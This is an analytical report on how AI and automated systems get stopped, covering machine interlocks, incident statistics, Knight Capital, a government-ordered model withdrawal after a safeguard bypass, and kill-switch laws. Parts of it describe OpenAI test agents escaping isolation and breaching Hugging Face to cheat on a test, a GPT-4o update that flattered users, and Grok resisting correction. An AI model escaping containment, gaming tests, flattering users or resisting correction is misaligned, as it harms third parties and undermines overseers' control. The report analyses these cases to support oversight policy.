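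Waymo restricted freeway driving the next day and began to resume it on June 25. On November 11, California's Department of Motor Vehicles restricted it again, calling the company's freeway operations "an imminent hazard to public safety". Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then took its cars off freeways across the country, although the order covered only California. Both stops were limited to one feature, as Waymo kept selling rides on other roads. They are evidence against the idea that a company paid for rides will always resist stopping, although the ban in its home state made the November decision less voluntary than the one in May.

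Later in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles over closed freeway lanes and a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals, Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The hand-signal problem may have come from the more decisive driving that Waymo had promised after the blackout, when police were directing traffic at many intersections. The timing fits, but hand signals are hard for software anyway. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, asks what a car should do if it loses sight of the officer, or if the person waving it through a red light isn't an officer.

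### Guards that workers bypass

In factories, the person who disables a safety stop is often the person it protects. Many machines have a guard door with an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the door. Workers can defeat some interlocks with a spare magnet or key that makes the door seem closed. Germany's accident insurers studied this practice in 2006 and found it widespread on metalworking machines. Workers commonly did it because guards slowed the work, blocked their view, or made it hard to set up a machine or clear a fault.

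Suppose a machine jams 15 times in an eight-hour shift, and opening the door and restarting takes two minutes each time, so the interlock adds half an hour of downtime per shift. If clearing a jam with the machine running causes an injury once in 100,000 times, a worker who clears 3,300 jams a year this way will be injured about once every 30 years on average. The worker saves time every day and will probably see no harm for years, which is the kind of drift that Rasmussen described.

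Workers who are told to leave the guard alone still face the jams and the lost half hour. Designers who follow ISO 14119, an international standard for interlocks, therefore consider why someone might want to defeat an interlock and try to reduce those reasons. For example, they can add a setup mode that lets the worker see the tool and finish the job with the door open. In this mode, the machine runs slowly and only while the worker holds down a switch.

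### What counts as a proper stop

Engineers of industrial machines also have a vocabulary for how a stop should happen. IEC 60204-1, the international standard for machines' electrical equipment, defines three stop categories. They translate fairly well to the refund agent:

| Category | Stop in a machine | Rough equivalent for the refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut power to the moving parts immediately | Kill the program, even halfway through a payment |
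| 1 | Bring the machine to a controlled halt, then cut the power | Let the agent record its current payment, then revoke its key |
| 2 | Bring the machine to a controlled halt and leave the power on | Pause the agent and leave its key in place |

No stop category is always safest. A category 0 stop begins soonest, but a heavy saw blade without power may spin for a long time, and a category 1 stop can use the motor to brake it. A category 2 stop lets a robot arm keep holding its load, but a fault or a mistaken command could move the arm again. The Cruise car's first halt resembled a category 2 stop, since the car was stationary but its software could still make it drive.

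ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1. The designer chooses between them by assessing the machine's risks. The emergency stop must be available at all times and override the machine's other functions. Once someone presses the button, the stop command must last until a person resets it by hand. Resetting it must not restart the machine, which requires a separate, deliberate command.

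Some of the recovery software described earlier would fail this last requirement, because it resumes pending refunds as soon as someone restores the agent's key. To follow the rule for machines, the retailer would have to hold those refunds until someone separately released them.

The standard also treats the emergency stop as a supplement to guards and other protections, not a replacement for them. A person has to notice the danger, reach the button and push it, and a hand can be in the press before then. Uber similarly relied on its operator to notice danger and respond, and the NTSB notes that people are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures.

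### When a more precise stop is safer

A protective device works only if it detects the danger and nobody has disabled it. If it would catch a share *s* of dangerous situations when on, and people bypass it for a share *b* of the time, it catches *s* × (1 − *b*) of them, assuming that danger is equally likely whether or not the device is on.

Suppose a strict guard catches 99% of dangerous situations when active, but stops the machine so often that workers bypass it 40% of the time. Overall, it catches 59% (0.99 × 0.6). A more precise guard that catches 95% when active, but that workers bypass only 5% of the time, catches 90% overall. The strict guard is better only if workers bypass it less than about 9% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show why a safety engineer can reasonably accept a few extra misses to avoid many needless stops.

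Reducing needless stops makes a system safer only if the reduction comes from better judgment, or if people would have disabled the stricter version. Uber's delay reduced needless braking without making the car better at recognizing a pedestrian. Waymo's information about power cuts may make its cars' decisions to stop more precise, because it identifies why the lights are dark. Waymo's rule about not obstructing buses reduced one kind of needless stop but also caused cars to abandon necessary ones.

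### Where online services differ

The main difference is that pausing an online AI service is usually less dangerous than stopping a car. Uber's car had 1.2 seconds after it recognized the emergency, and both braking and carrying on could hurt someone. An online service can usually hold a refund for an hour while a person checks it, without physically endangering anyone. AI developers therefore have less excuse than car makers for suppressing a stop because it might be a false alarm. The exceptions are services that people need immediately, such as emergency advice, and agents that are halfway through an action.

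The harm also falls on different people. Many workers bypass guards even though they risk their own hands. An AI company may bear little of the harm from loosening a check, so it could be more tempted to do it. A bypassed guard endangers the people near one machine, and a safety inspector may have to find each one, whereas an AI company can remove or restore a check for every user with one central change.

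Vehicles and machines differ from AI services most in the evidence available after a failure. A fatal crash leaves recorded speeds, video and a public investigation, and Waymo has to report safety defects to NHTSA even when nobody is hurt. When an AI service suppresses a warning and lets a harmful action through, there may be no visible accident to investigate. The physical cases show fairly well how needless stops lead people to weaken necessary ones, but they can't show how often this happens in software.

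## What happened when systems had to be stopped

Few regulators publish findings about AI failures the way crash investigators do about crashes. The best substitute is the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's catalog of publicly reported AI harms. Perez used it to find out how often anyone stopped a harmful system.

### Four incidents in five had no stop

The database held 1,480 incidents in May 2026, about half of them from 2024 or later. Perez set aside 80 to develop his coding rules. He then had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, read the reports on the other 1,400 and classify each incident independently. After removing 187 in which AI was only incidental to the harm, he had 1,213. In 972 of these, or 80%, nothing interrupted the system. The other 241 divide as follows:

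| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A company's decision, such as withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from a government agency | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cutoff by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Kill switches in the strict sense were the least common way to stop a system. In more typical cases, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 after it began producing racist posts, and a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro in 2022.

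Perez doesn't count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm was already complete, which helps explain why the share of stops is so low. For example, a security robot at a California shopping mall ran into a small child in 2016 and then resumed its patrol. The mall docked its robots within days, but Perez records no stop. The distinction isn't clear, though, because he counts Uber's suspension of testing after its car killed the woman in Tempe.

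The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80% of the incidents. Perez settled some of the disagreements himself and most of the others with rules he had set in advance. When no other rule applied, he assumed that a stop had occurred. The opposite assumption raises the share without a stop to about 86%. He also checked 24 of the harder incidents on which the models had agreed and changed the coding in five. The 80% figure is therefore approximate, but coding errors are unlikely to overturn the general pattern.

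A larger problem is that successful stops often go unreported. Suppose 1,000 systems malfunction and operators quickly stop 700 of them. If 5% of those 700 cases and half of the other 300 reach the database, it will contain 35 incidents with a stop and 150 without. The database would show no stop in 81% of incidents, even though operators stopped 70% of the systems. These figures are invented, but they show that Perez's result could occur even if operators usually stop their systems in time.

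### Why nobody stopped them

Perez also found no incident in which a stop was impossible even in principle. In 340 of the 972 incidents without a stop, someone had a way to stop the system and didn't use it. In the other 632, something necessary was missing. He classed the missing element as legal or institutional in 506 of these, meaning that the technology existed but nobody had the authority to require its use. In the remaining 126, somebody would have had to build the technology first.

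The figure of 506 depends heavily on Perez's rule that harms from deepfakes and similar content automatically count as legal gaps, which Claude cited in 331 of the cases. Among systems that act by themselves over several steps, technical gaps instead outnumber legal ones, 30 to five. Only six of those 30 involved software agents, and most of the rest involved vehicles and robots, so the data are of little use for judging systems like the refund agent.

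None of the codes that Perez describes records commercial motive. Commercial pressure may explain some of the 340 unused stops, but an operator may also leave a system running because it doesn't know about the harm or doesn't believe the reports. Commercial pressure may also explain some of the 506 legal gaps, because a company that could have switched off its own system but had no legal duty to might fall into either group. In 273 cases, the two models disagreed about which group applied. Rereading these incidents and recording what the operator knew, what it stood to lose and what reason it gave could help show whether commercial pressure played a part.

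Systems that act by themselves were stopped in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for ordinary tools. This is mildly encouraging, because it suggests that more automation did not make systems harder to stop. However, Perez warns that his classification of autonomy is among the least reliable parts of the study, and many of the autonomous systems are vehicles, which regulators can order off the road. He found only two incidents in which a system seemed to resist being stopped: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which kept inserting a political topic into unrelated answers in 2025 despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

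### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, a program at Knight Capital, a US broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, made trades in about 45 minutes that cost the company more than $460 million. The program was conventional software, but it acted by itself and very fast, as an AI agent can. The US Securities and Exchange Commission reconstructed what happened in *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), a settled order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

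Knight had been installing new code on the eight servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked the work. That server still contained Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on, so some orders meant for the new code activated the old function on the missed server. Power Peg originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg, which no longer stopped when an order was filled.

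Knight had time to prevent the loss before the market opened at 9:30 a.m. From about 8:01, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that identified the error as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. After the market opened, the eighth server turned 212 customer orders into millions of orders, which produced about 4 million trades, or roughly 1,500 a second.

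Senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account when the market opened. Their monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, didn't show the account's limit and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers searched for the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. Rolling back a recent release is a standard remedy for an outage, but here it activated Power Peg on those servers too.

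Commercial pressure is a poor explanation for the delay, because Knight itself bore most of the loss, which averaged about $10 million a minute. Suppose that disconnecting from the market after five minutes would have cost Knight $5 million in lost business and saved it about $409 million. Disconnecting would then have made financial sense for Knight if there was even a 1.2% chance that the trades were a mistake, and staff could already see a huge position that they couldn't explain.

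The SEC instead blames missing controls and procedures. It concluded that Knight's technology staff needed "clear guidance" on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system, and Knight had no procedures for handling a serious incident. Without such guidance, engineers seem to have done what they would do in an outage and tried to repair the service while it ran. In this way, habits formed around uptime can delay a stop even when stopping is in the company's financial interest.

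An automatic limit would have stopped the trading much faster than a person. Knight had set a $2 million limit for the account, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions came to about $6.65 billion, an average of $2.5 million a second. At that rate, an enforced limit would have halted trading within about a second. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups. Ten months before this failure, a desk had mistakenly traded on test data and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't check whether others could make similar errors.

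### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June 2026 is the clearest case of a government stopping AI models already in commercial use. It began on Thursday, June 11, two days after the launch, when Amazon told senior US officials that its researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Accounts of the next day differ on how much notice Anthropic had, largely because the government made its demand first by phone and later by letter.

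| Time on June 12 (Eastern) | Event |
|---|---|
| Morning | Officials spend hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 |
| 1:00 p.m. | The government phones Anthropic and gives it 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 2:30 p.m. | The deadline passes with the models still available |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives the written order |
| 8:50 p.m. | Anthropic posts a notice that it has suspended access |
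| About 10:00 p.m. | Users have lost access |

The accounts of the morning talks and the phone call come from anonymous sources on opposite sides, quoted in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the letter. The time of the notice is from a copy kept by the monitoring site IsDown, *We’ve suspended access to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* (2026).

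The letter required government approval before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), it threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic cut off every user because the order took effect immediately and the company couldn't verify anyone's nationality in real time.

Anthropic withdrew the models at most about 4 hours and 40 minutes after the letter arrived, and about nine hours after the phone call. The shorter figure is a better measure of how long the stop took, because Anthropic hadn't decided to withdraw the models before the letter arrived. It is still an upper limit, since the company spent part of the evening talking to officials and working out how to comply.

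### Whether the cost delayed Anthropic's decision

Officials and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) quotes a source familiar with the administration's thinking, who said Anthropic's initial position was that "this is not a real issue" and that it would do nothing. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem. Another source on the government's side told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

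Anthropic had strong commercial reasons to resist the stop. It had just raised $65 billion, had filed to go public and, by its own account, had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. But it also had a reasonable technical argument that the bypass was narrow and that other public models could find the same flaws. Its later tests supported this argument. A company that thinks an alarm is false will resist a stop even when little revenue is at stake, so the delay alone doesn't show that revenue influenced the decision.

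Several weeks earlier, the government had asked Anthropic to cut off access to a Mythos model for a foreign telecommunications company, which officials suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic did so quickly. Anthropic therefore appears to have acted promptly when a stop affected one customer but argued when a stop would affect everyone, which fits the claim about commercial pressure. However, the two requests rested on different evidence, and the White House says it had threatened export controls over the telecom company as well.

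By contrast, Amazon reported the bypass to Anthropic and then to the government, even though it stood to lose money from a withdrawal. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sold access to Fable 5 through its own cloud. However, Amazon may not have expected the government to go as far as it did, and at least five other companies also called officials.

### Carrying out the stop and undoing it

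Anthropic didn't run every service that offered Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it needed other companies to help cut off access. It asked AWS to revoke access to both models for all users in all regions, according to the notice copied in IsDown's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026). Other Claude models kept working. At Netlify, a web-hosting company that resells access to AI models, customers' requests to Fable 5 began to fail.

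Status pages give a misleading record of how long this stop lasted and how serious it was. IsDown's *AI Gateway* (2026) shows that Netlify marked its incident as resolved after about 49 hours, more than two weeks before Fable 5 returned. According to IsDown's automatic summary, access had been restored. The site also lists Anthropic's withdrawal of its most capable models as a "minor" outage.

Restarting took far longer than stopping. Anthropic's technical staff were in Washington by June 14, but talks reached an impasse two days later. The company then trained the classifier that blocks the reported technique. The government allowed some US organizations to use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own services on July 1 and promised to restore it on the cloud platforms as quickly as possible.

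A developer may refuse a brief precautionary pause because it fears that officials won't let it restart. Suppose a pause costs the developer $20,000 an hour and would prevent $10 million of harm if the alarm is real. A one-hour pause is worthwhile if the alarm has at least a 0.2% chance of being real. If the developer expects to be offline for 18 days, the cost is $8.64 million and the threshold rises to 86%. Refusing for that reason would probably have been a mistake in June, if officials were right that a voluntary pause would have avoided the order.

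### How people reacted

Customers had little warning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the loss of Fable 5 "unprecedented and deeply jarring" for developers and early adopters. Anthropic apologized for the disruption, but it couldn't restore the model while the order was in force, even though customers were angry.

Several security experts thought the government had overreacted. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had read Amazon's report, told Axios that the response was "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking questions that defenders normally ask. Danny Jenkins, who heads the security company ThreatLocker, said such restrictions would hold back the US without affecting criminals. Anthropic had chosen to share the report with Moussouris, and both experts work in an industry that benefits from access to capable models.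 Anthropic's own tests supported their view, but the company had an interest in getting its model back. Anthropic also reports that government testers later agreed that Fable 5's safeguards were very strong, even before the change. The testers' judgment carries more weight, although it concerned the safeguards as a whole and not the decision to issue the order.

The legal basis for the order was also uncertain. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because Congress had not designed the powers it relied on for publicly accessible AI systems. Anthropic still complied within hours, which suggests that a threat of criminal penalties can stop a model long before a court decides whether the threat is lawful.

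The order cut off allies as well as adversaries, and Herrera and Nolan report that foreign governments joined the debate over whether it set a dangerous precedent. An industry source quoted in Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) warned that foreign customers would be slower to commit to American AI if they thought Washington could disable it. If that happens, stopping a system will also cost the developer future sales, and both companies and governments may hesitate longer next time.

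### An attack that the target stopped

OpenAI was testing AI agents in July 2026 when they escaped from an isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring the models' hacking ability and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents were looking for information to help them cheat on the test. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that they carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

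Hugging Face detected the intrusion and stopped it on its own servers without knowing where it came from. Perez reports that OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents four days later. OpenAI says its security team had also noticed unusual activity internally, and that Hugging Face was already containing the attack when the two companies made contact.

Hugging Face could end the attack on itself, but it couldn't switch off the agents, which ran on OpenAI's computers. The agents had also used accounts on four other online services, each of which could have blocked only the activity on its own service. OpenAI could stop every agent at once, but first it had to find out that they were responsible. No customer depended on the test, so pressure for uptime doesn't explain the delay.

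OpenAI later deactivated and encrypted an unreleased model involved in the attack, and tightened its internal controls "at the cost of research velocity". Like Anthropic's suspension of internet access for its own evaluations in October, these measures didn't interrupt a paid service. OpenAI's statement didn't announce the withdrawal of GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model that also took part. There is a good reason to treat that model differently, because the version customers use has in place the safeguards that OpenAI reduced for the test. Keeping it available would also have protected revenue, so it's unclear from this case which motive mattered.

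### Two reversals over GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the update had made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. A rollback like this need not interrupt service, because the previous version takes over. That makes it one of the easiest stops for a company to accept, provided the previous version is safe, which it was not at Knight.

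In August 2025, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI brought it back for paying customers. The episode supports the argument that people who depend on a system will resist losing it, and that a company may give in if it is free to change its mind, as Anthropic was not in June 2026. The episode doesn't show that OpenAI would restore a model it considered dangerous, because it hadn't removed GPT-4o as a safety measure.

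### How the stops compare

| Case | Who could stop the system | Time involved | Did the cost of stopping cause delay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight Capital | Knight | About 45 minutes from the market's opening | Probably not |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic, or the government by legal order | Under 5 hours from the letter, about 9 from the phone call | Possibly before the letter |
| Attack on Hugging Face | Hugging Face on its own servers, OpenAI for the agents | 4 days for OpenAI to trace the attack | No sign of it |
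| GPT-4o update | OpenAI | Days from release to rollback | Unclear |

The times can't be ranked because they measure different things. Knight's 45 minutes include the time spent noticing the problem and searching for its cause. OpenAI's four days are the time it took to identify the source of an attack that Hugging Face had already stopped. The June withdrawal is the only case with a recorded order from which to start counting the time.

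Even so, the main problem seems to have been knowing when to stop the systems, rather than stopping them quickly. Knight's staff had no rule for when to disconnect, OpenAI didn't know that its agents were attacking another company, and Anthropic and the government spent much of June 12 arguing about whether the danger was real. Neither the SEC's account of Knight nor Anthropic's account of June describes recovery software restarting a system that people had stopped. This is only weak evidence against the worry about automatic restarts, because neither case involved an agent with queued jobs and saved progress.

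The June case shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours when the law compels it. That is quick for a dispute between a company and a government but would be very slow for the retailer. An agent service that performs 50 actions a second would perform about 840,000 in 4 hours and 40 minutes. If each were a wrong $40 refund, the total would be $33.6 million.

The withdrawal also worked because every authorized copy of the models ran on Anthropic's own servers or on those of cloud companies that cooperated. It would not have worked for models with published weights.

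## Laws that require a stop and obligations that require continuity

The June withdrawal relied on export controls, not on a law about stopping AI. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes an argument by the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein that the US government has enormous power over advanced AI but no coherent legal framework for deciding when to use it. A few laws elsewhere require companies to be able to stop AI systems. Other laws require companies to keep important services running. These duties conflict less than they might seem to, because continuity laws mostly protect the service rather than the AI system that helps provide it.

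### The EU's stop button

The EU's AI Act has strict rules for *high-risk* systems, including many used in employment and education. Under Article 14(4)(e), the people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, must build this in. Under Article 26(5), the deployer, which is the company using the system, must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system may present a risk even when staff follow the instructions for use.

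Neither duty applies yet. Both were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them in a regulation that came into force on July 27, according to the law firm Cooley. Another law firm, Garrigues, gives the new dates as December 2, 2027, for uses listed in the Act and August 2, 2028, for systems built into regulated products. The retailer's refund assistant probably wouldn't be subject to either duty even then, because customer service isn't on the Act's list.

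These duties leave much of the decision to companies that lose money when a system stops. As Perez points out, the deployer judges for itself whether there is a risk and monitors the system according to the provider's instructions. No public authority can order anyone to use the stop button. National authorities can order a recall, which may include disabling the system, but the operator can have up to fifteen working days to comply, and nobody has to confirm that the system has stopped.

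Responsibility can also move to a company that is less able to stop the system. A firm that puts its own name on a high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, becomes the provider. The original developer may still run the underlying model, but its remaining duty to cooperate covers showing that the system complies with the Act, not stopping it.

The postponement does not affect the European Commission's separate power over general-purpose models, which developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic sell for many uses. The Commission can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall such a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

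### Seven binding laws out of forty

Perez examined forty laws, standards and company policies on AI and found a binding stop requirement in only seven: the EU AI Act, two South Korean laws, two sets of Chinese rules, Vietnam's AI law and California's AI Transparency Act. Only the EU Act, one of the Korean laws and Vietnam's law provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others mostly require suspending a service or ending a customer's right to use it.

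Under South Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the function, so an agency could order a company to use a control it doesn't have. Perez also doubts that a power spread across the whole government would work in a real emergency. The country's newer AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the minister order a company to end a violation, but only after an investigation.

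Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, divides responsibility most clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and the authorities can also require a suspension.

As of Perez's October survey, no US state required developers to be able to halt a running model. California requires developers to report certain critical incidents, and New York will from January 2027. Twelve states have passed laws on companion chatbots, but none requires the operator to end a conversation, even with a user who expresses suicidal thoughts. California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to requiring a stop. If a customer modifies a licensed system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated, the provider must revoke that customer's license within 96 hours of finding out, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

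The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI provide for delaying or withholding a model in some circumstances, but not for stopping one already in use. Microsoft's 2022 standard is more practical because it asks teams to describe how they would turn features off and how long the change would take to reach every endpoint.

Perez's count of seven understates how much law on stopping exists, because it excludes laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving and financial trading. The rules on financial trading are more exact than the AI Act's.

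### Kill functions in trading

Since January 2018, EU rules have required investment firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which lets them immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on any or all of the trading venues they use. Firms must also know which algorithm and which trader or client is responsible for each order, so they can cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest.

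This rule defines the stop by a result that engineers can test. An equivalent rule for the retailer would require it to be able to cancel every unpaid refund. Canceling orders doesn't reverse completed trades, however. A faulty program can also send new orders immediately, so the trading firm has to halt the program as well.

The US Market Access Rule, adopted by the Securities and Exchange Commission in 2010, relies more on prevention. It requires brokers to have automatic controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. Requiring these controls doesn't ensure that they work. The rule was already in force when Knight Capital's trading program failed, and the SEC penalized the firm for violating it.

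### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face. The bill covers AI systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power at US cloud prices. It would apply to companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The retailer would almost certainly fall below that threshold.

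Covered companies would have to be able to:

- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days. It would have to consider whether a stop could disrupt critical infrastructure and whether to also require milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one ability, or moving work that depends on the model to a backup or an earlier version.

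The secretary of homeland security could order a stop after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred and consulting the secretary of commerce and the director of national intelligence. Covered incidents include an AI system sabotaging a lawful shutdown, hiding its actions from monitoring, or pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. They also include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.

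The bill requires the order to be proportionate and the secretary to report it to Congress. The company must preserve the model and its records and, where practicable, notify users. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider. The request doesn't suspend the order, and it fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The company can also challenge the order in a federal appeals court within 60 days.

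Perez notes that the bill sets no time limit on an order and no conditions for restarting. A developer that expected a long shutdown would therefore have the same reason as in June to resist a brief precautionary pause.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. For a company that earns $500 million a year from the system, or about $1.4 million a day, the maximum fine is roughly fifteen times the income it would lose by complying. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, it is only about 15% of that income. The maximum fine equals the lost income at about $7.3 billion a year. Even the largest developers would probably comply, because the government could also go to court and open defiance would damage their reputation. The EU's maximum fine scales better with company size. For any company large enough for the percentage to apply, it is 3% of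 annual revenue, or about eleven days' revenue.

### The case for the bill and the objections

The sponsors want a dependable way to shut down dangerous models and a clear legal process for ordering a shutdown. Lieu warned that powerful systems can "even resist human intervention", according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, said no law guarantees that developers can shut down a model that malfunctions or escapes human control. Perez's survey supports him on American AI law.

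In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (2026), an article for the legal site Lawfare, Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier argue that kill-switch proposals leave it "dangerously unclear" who would activate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

Lieu's bill is fairly clear about who decides, because it names one official, but a shutdown order would have limited effect. The required controls apply to the developer's own system, and Perez points out that they don't cover servers, chips or power supplies. If the government ordered OpenAI to stop a model, a customer's agent could switch to another developer's model and continue. An order also couldn't shut off copies of a published model that people had already downloaded.

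The bill is least clear about when a stop is justified. Many ordinary malfunctions, perhaps even the wrong refunds, could count as pursuing a goal that the developer or operator didn't intend. Yet the bill might not have covered either of the summer's main cases. In June, officials worried that people could bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but a model that answers a forbidden question isn't clearly pursuing an unintended goal.

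The attack on Hugging Face began during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers only systems offered to third parties. The government could argue that the testing exclusion doesn't apply, because the bill defines red-teaming, one form of such testing, as happening in a controlled environment, and the agents had left that environment. It could add that one of the models involved was already on sale.

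The timing is also a problem when agents act quickly, because the secretary could act only after an incident, and the company would have up to 15 days to report it. The company could stop the system in the meantime, but the bill doesn't directly require it to.

Senator John Kennedy's proposed AI Emergency Button Act would let companies decide whether to use the switch. Kennedy tried to speed it through the Senate on September 16, but Rand Paul objected. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. His objection is reasonable for a requirement with no clear limits. Lieu's thresholds partly address it by covering only large developers, but a hospital's software could still stop working if the model it relies on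 were shut down.

In late November, Lieu's bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. He wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends in early January, after which he would have to reintroduce it. He would then be in a stronger position, because Democrats will control the House and have elected him to their fourth-ranking post there.

### Laws that require services to continue

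The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep their critical or important functions going when technology fails. They need continuity plans, backups and a way to leave an important technology supplier without disrupting their business. They must also prioritize resuming their activities after an incident. Staff who follow that rule mechanically could treat a deliberate stop as a fault to fix, much as recovery software does.

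But DORA also requires firms to design their networks so that they can cut connections instantly to keep a problem from spreading. Other laws combine the two kinds of duty as well:

| Law | Stopping | Continuity |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Provide a stop button, and suspend use if there is a risk | Make the system as resilient as possible to errors and faults |
| EU trading rules | Be able to cancel all unexecuted orders immediately | Have continuity arrangements for failures of trading systems |
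| DORA | Be able to cut network connections instantly | Keep critical or important functions running |
| AI Kill Switch Act (not passed) | Be able to stop output, end access and shut down | No duty on companies, but officials must consider backups and critical infrastructure |

Article 15 of the AI Act requires resilience and suggests redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans, as one way to achieve it. A spare copy that takes over after a crash helps satisfy Article 15, but if it also took over after a deliberate stop, it would defeat the stop button that Article 14 requires. The provider therefore has to make the button apply to every copy.

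Public contracts can also require continuity. A long-standing clause in US federal service contracts states that the services are vital to the government and must continue without interruption. Most of its practical requirements concern the handover to the next contractor, so it gives little guidance on what should happen if a supplier stops an AI system for safety reasons partway through a contract.

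None of these laws forbids a company from switching off an AI system. Perez reviewed US continuity rules for health records, the power grid and banks, and found that none of them requires an organization to be able to provide its service without AI. He proposes requiring hospitals, banks and utilities to maintain a minimum level of service during an AI stoppage, such as the ability to triage patients, authorize payments or supply water.

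### A bank that has to do both

Suppose a European bank uses an AI system to assess loan applicants. The AI Act lists this use as high-risk, and the bank has classed lending as a critical or important function under DORA. In 2028, staff notice that the system is rejecting unusually many applicants from certain districts, even though they have used it as instructed. If the bank has reason to think this presents a risk, such as unlawful discrimination, it must suspend the system but keep lending.

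The bank presses the stop button at 11 a.m. To reach a safe state, the system must queue the applications it was working on rather than reject them. The bank then returns to an older scorecard, a fixed formula based on income and debt, and sends unclear cases to loan officers. It also needs to review recent rejections, because the stop doesn't reverse them.

The capacity of this backup partly determines whether it satisfies both duties. Suppose the bank receives 2,000 applications each working day and the scorecard settles 70% of them, leaving 600 for the officers. At 20 minutes per application, an officer can decide 24 in an eight-hour day, so 25 officers can keep up indefinitely. With ten officers, the backlog grows by 360 a day and reaches 720 after two days, which is three days' work for them. If the continuity plan commits the bank to deciding applications within three working days,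 ten officers can cover a two-day suspension but not one that lasts through a two-week investigation.

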